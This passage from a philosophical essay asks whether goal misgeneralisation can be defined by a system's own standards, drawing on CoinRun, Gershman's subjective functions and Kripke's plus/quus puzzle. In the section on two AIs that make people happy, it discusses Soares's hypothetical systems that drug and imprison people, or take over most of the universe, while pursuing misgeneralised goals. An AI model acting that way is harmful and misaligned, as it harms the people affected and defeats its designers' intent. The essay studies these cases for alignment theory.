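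The system doesn't have a wrong goal under either description, and the same choice between descriptions seems to arise for any system. But the dilemma depends on the assumptions that a system has a single goal, that the goal stays the same, and that the system can't be mistaken about what its goal amounts to. Denying any of these might avoid the dilemma.

### An actor that ignores its critic

The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses its moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. During training, the learning algorithm uses these estimates to determine which moves to reinforce. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

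Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor whose behaviour matched the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through. They conclude that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic had learned "move to the wall", and they call this mismatch another example of goal misgeneralisation.

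The critic's estimates can supply the standard that a strict definition needs only if they amount to the network's goal, which is doubtful. If they did, the actor would be departing from a standard within the same trained network, like a person who thinks she should leave a party and stays. But the actor doesn't use the critic when it plays, so we could delete the critic after training and the agent would make the same moves. The critic's estimates are also forecasts. A high estimate at the wall was accurate in training because the reward usually arrived there. At the permeable wall the estimate was false, which is more like a mistaken belief than a frustrated desire.

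Asking which part holds the goal therefore leads back to the dilemma. If the actor holds it, going through the wall was a success. If the critic holds it, the network had a goal, but its actor chose the wrong moves for reaching it. In the original test levels, where the wall was solid, the agent ended up at the wall, so running past the coin was not a failure by either part's proxy.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could also go wrong when its critic has learned the true values. The critic would then assign high value to coins while the actor ran past them, so the network would fail by a standard it contained. But that standard would match the designers' only because of what the critic happened to learn. If the critic had assigned high value to walls instead, an actor that collected coins would equally fail by the network's own standard.

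An internal judge more plausibly represents the system's goal if it helps choose what the system does. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and have an estimator that can reject "mis-generalized targets". Judging a target includes working out whether and how the agent can reach it, which the paper treats as a matter of capability. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level would pass that test easily, because the agent is very good at getting there.

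### When the goal changes

A system could also fail by its own goal if its goal changed after training, because we could judge the later goal by the earlier one. This doesn't fit CoinRun, where the agent was already moving right in training. The agent didn't learn from the test levels, so its network was the same before and after the experimenters moved the coin. The network also kept no memory between moves, so a new goal couldn't form during a level.

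Mini and colleagues concluded that their maze network has several goals and that the situation determines which it pursues. But if a network has always been disposed to pursue cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, it doesn't abandon a goal when it heads for the corner.

Soares mentions an AI whose goals shift heavily as it reflects and modifies itself. People's goals change too. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the example of having a baby, which can radically alter what a person finds rewarding. A new mother who now prefers evenings at home hasn't made a mistake. Either set of goals might make the evenings she spent pursuing the other look wasted, and her old goals aren't correct just because she had them first.

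It might matter if she had a goal about her future goals. A man who resolves at twenty never to care about money, and at forty cares mostly about money, has arguably failed at something. If he has dropped the resolution, it is a fact about his past, and a strict definition can't use it as the standard because it can use only facts about the system as it is now. If he still holds the resolution, he has two conflicting goals, and it is unclear which sets the standard, as with the actor and the critic.

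### Goals chosen by a higher objective

Gershman's paper is about agents that change their goals on purpose. In one experiment he describes, a box of stickers sat at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral. Following the spiral was an inefficient way to get stickers, but it was the point of the game the children had chosen.

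He proposes that an agent could choose its goals using a *subjective function*, a higher-order objective defined by features of the agent itself and not by an external task. His main example is *expected prediction error*, which measures how much better a goal would turn out than the agent expects:

U_g = V_g − V̂_g

V_g is the reward the agent would collect on average by pursuing goal g, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂_g is the agent's own estimate of it. If an agent expects 0.3 from a maze but would actually get 0.9, U is the difference, 0.6, and the maze is an attractive goal. Once the agent's estimate rises to 0.9, U is zero and the agent has reason to try something else.

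This provides a standard by which a goal can be wrong, though Gershman doesn't present it as a theory of misgeneralisation. If an agent keeps solving a maze it has mastered, its goal is no longer a good one by its own subjective function, whatever its designers hoped. Gershman warns that agents of this kind may persist too long with unpromising goals. However, this isn't the standard we want for CoinRun, because an agent that had completely mastered the game would be just as wrong to fetch another coin as to run to the end again.

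The dilemma also arises when an agent chooses its own goals. An agent that picks a goal with a low score on its subjective function has planned badly by its own standard, while one that picks the goal with the highest score has done nothing wrong. The agent has no further standard for judging the subjective function itself. Gershman says that, in a narrow technical sense, any such function is as good as any other. He prefers some to others partly because of what "we would like" agents to do, such as pursue a wide range of goals without getting stuck in loops. So whether the agent has the right subjective function again depends on a designer's wishes.

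### Two AIs that make people happy

The remaining option is that a system might be mistaken about what its own goal consists of. Soares's post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* describes two imaginary AIs that behave alike in training, telling people jokes, buying them flowers and listening to their troubles. The first AI cares about making people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness. When it becomes more capable, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The second AI has other drives, for things like energy and memory, which happened to balance in a way that made people happy. When it becomes more capable, that balance breaks down and it uses most of the universe for those other things.

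Soares thinks "misgeneralization" fits the second AI even worse than the first, because the second never really pursued happiness. The second AI has done nothing wrong by its own goals, because it is getting what its drives were for. A commenter compared it to the alliance against the Nazis, which gave way to a different equilibrium once the war was won, a change that didn't require any ally to misunderstand its own aims.

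The first AI is a more promising case for a strict definition. Suppose its goal really is for people to be happy, and the drugged prisoners aren't happy. It may know where they are, what the drug does and how they feel, and be mistaken only about whether this counts as happiness. That mistake is different from failing to see a coin or planning a bad route. The AI would fail by its own goal while competently producing something else, which is very close to what we mean by goal misgeneralisation.

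Some commenters doubted that the two AIs differ in this way. One suggested that both were pursuing "shmappiness", which coincided with happiness in training but not afterwards. If so, the first AI has succeeded if the prisoners have plenty of shmappiness. Another commenter thought it mattered whether the prisoners were actually happy. If they were, the AI would have made no mistake about happiness, however much everyone else objected to the cells.

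An AI's understanding of the word "happiness" wouldn't settle which goal it has. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people mean by the word, and to know that drugging everyone probably doesn't count. But he points out that the concept an AI pursues can differ from the one it uses to understand us. It could correctly report that the prisoners aren't happy in our sense and still leave them where they are. For the AI to be mistaken by the standard of its own goal, the concept it pursues would have to not count the prisoners as happy, even though the AI consistently acts as if it did.

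### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what could make a concept apply correctly to new cases. In the puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it, someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

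| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All her past answers fit both rules. The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using the word as before. Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but thinks there ought to be some fact that refutes it. The sceptic grants that she has perfect knowledge of her own mind and past behaviour, so the problem isn't that she has forgotten what she meant. She may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction in the same way.

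Even if she was always disposed to answer 125, that doesn't show she meant plus. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that meaning plus has an "infinitary character", since it implies endless truths about how one ought to use the word. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who never carries will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is correct, so her answer isn't a mistake.

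The puzzle applies to goals as well as words. A desire for a particular cigar is not satisfied by another brand, so something must determine what would satisfy it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) suggests that rules are models of consistencies in behaviour, not the source of the behaviour. If goals are also models of this kind, an unexpected action shows that our model of the system was wrong, not that the system did anything wrong.

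In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models, treating a model's training as its finite history of use. In their tests, models were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed for longer ones. They also examined six proposed methods for helping models learn the right rule. Many of these extended the range of lengths that models could handle, but none removed the collapse.

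Barman and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that the models hadn't learned addition. The collapse doesn't show that the models were correctly following some other rule, since a model whose rule was addition could also make systematic mistakes with long numbers. The researchers could mark the answers wrong because they already knew the models were supposed to add, having chosen tasks where "the intended extension can be specified independently".

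The CoinRun agent most resembles the person who never carries, though neither Kripke nor Barman's group discusses CoinRun. We know that the agent runs past the coin when the coin is away from the wall, just as we know that she answers 28. To say that the agent fails by its own goal, we would need a reason to treat this behaviour as a mistake about its goal rather than as evidence of a different goal.

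### What could make one continuation correct

One answer to Kripke appeals to *idealised dispositions*. Simon Blackburn notes that a glass would break if someone struck it near a distant star, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, perhaps an ordinary person would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could keep using the methods she uses for small ones. Boghossian replies that an ordinary glass could be near the star, but the person would need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

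Jared Warren tries to deal with mistakes by considering only normal conditions, in which a person is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. On his account, she means addition if she reliably gives the sum in those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could still mean some other function and be calculating it incorrectly. The description of normal conditions would have to exclude every such function without assuming that she means addition.

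For a trained network, normal conditions might include undamaged connections, a clear image and enough time to finish. The CoinRun agent had all of these and still ran past the coin. Counting levels with a moved coin as abnormal would leave only levels like those in training, where pursuing either goal leads to the same moves. It would also rely on facts about training, which a strict definition can't use.

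A more useful idealisation might give the system extra information and time to reflect, without retraining it. If Soares's first AI would then release its prisoners, we would have some reason to say that it had misunderstood its own goal. If it would keep them drugged however long it reflected, this test would give us no reason to say so. The test counts only mistakes that the system would correct itself. It doesn't help with CoinRun, because that agent can't reflect on its goal.

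On reflection, a system may also find that its goal never determined what to do in the new case. A participant in the forum discussion *what i mean by alignment is in large part about making* imagines an AI that sets out to make "watery looking stuff" and later learns that such stuff can contain either ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form. Different parts of the AI might favour different kinds, so it keeps undoing its own work. That is wasteful by either goal, but it doesn't show that one of them is the correct reading of the original.

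David Lewis offered a different answer, that some properties are more *natural* than others and therefore better candidates for what we mean. On this view, to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas to quadd is to do something different. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

To use Lewis's idea for networks, we would need a ranking of goals that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. The ranking might exclude "get coins until next Tuesday, then avoid them", but "reach the end of the level" is an ordinary goal. "Get the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise go to the end" sounds like quus, but it is a longer description of the same goal. In the gem maze, colour seems no less natural than shape. Lewis also uses naturalness to choose between meanings that fit a person's dispositions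 equally well, but "get the coin" doesn't fit the CoinRun agent's dispositions once the coin has moved.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses symmetry to describe what it means to extend a function on lists consistently. For example, removing every 7 from a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it and then removing every 7. A procedure that reversed lists of up to 20 items and left longer ones alone would break this rule. If we removed the only 7 from a list of 21 items, the remaining 20 would come out in a different order depending on which step we did first.

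This makes "going on in the same way" precise, but someone still has to choose the symmetry. If we reflect the ten-cell corridor and everything in it, a coin-seeker's path is reflected too. If we move only the coin, the path of an agent that always walks right stays the same. Each agent goes on in the same way under one of these symmetries, and neither symmetry is obviously correct. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) looks for rules in the symmetries of a system's own dynamics, which would suit a strict definition better. But moving the coin doesn't affect the agent that always walks right, so its own symmetry suggests the rule "walk right", which it follows perfectly.

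Hannah Ginsborg answers that a person means something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take those uses to be appropriate, even without first having a rule in mind. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a pattern of uses someone finds appropriate can still fit more than one meaning. On Ginsborg's account, a network would need some state that served as taking its own responses to be appropriate. The nearest thing in the CoinRun agent is the critic, which gave high scores to the wall.

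Kripke's own answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the speaker's community. We say that someone means addition when her answers agree with the community's often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. This practice helps us choose a grocer who will sell us five apples when we ask for five. Barman and colleagues point out that other people continually correct a speaker, whereas a language model being tested faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

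Soares's first AI could be wrong about happiness by community practice, since English speakers don't call a drugged prisoner happy. This standard doesn't depend on what anybody wanted from the AI. But it lies outside the trained system, so a strict definition can't use it. It also applies only if the concept the AI pursues has to be judged by our use of the word. The CoinRun agent doesn't use words, and the only correction it received was the reward in training.
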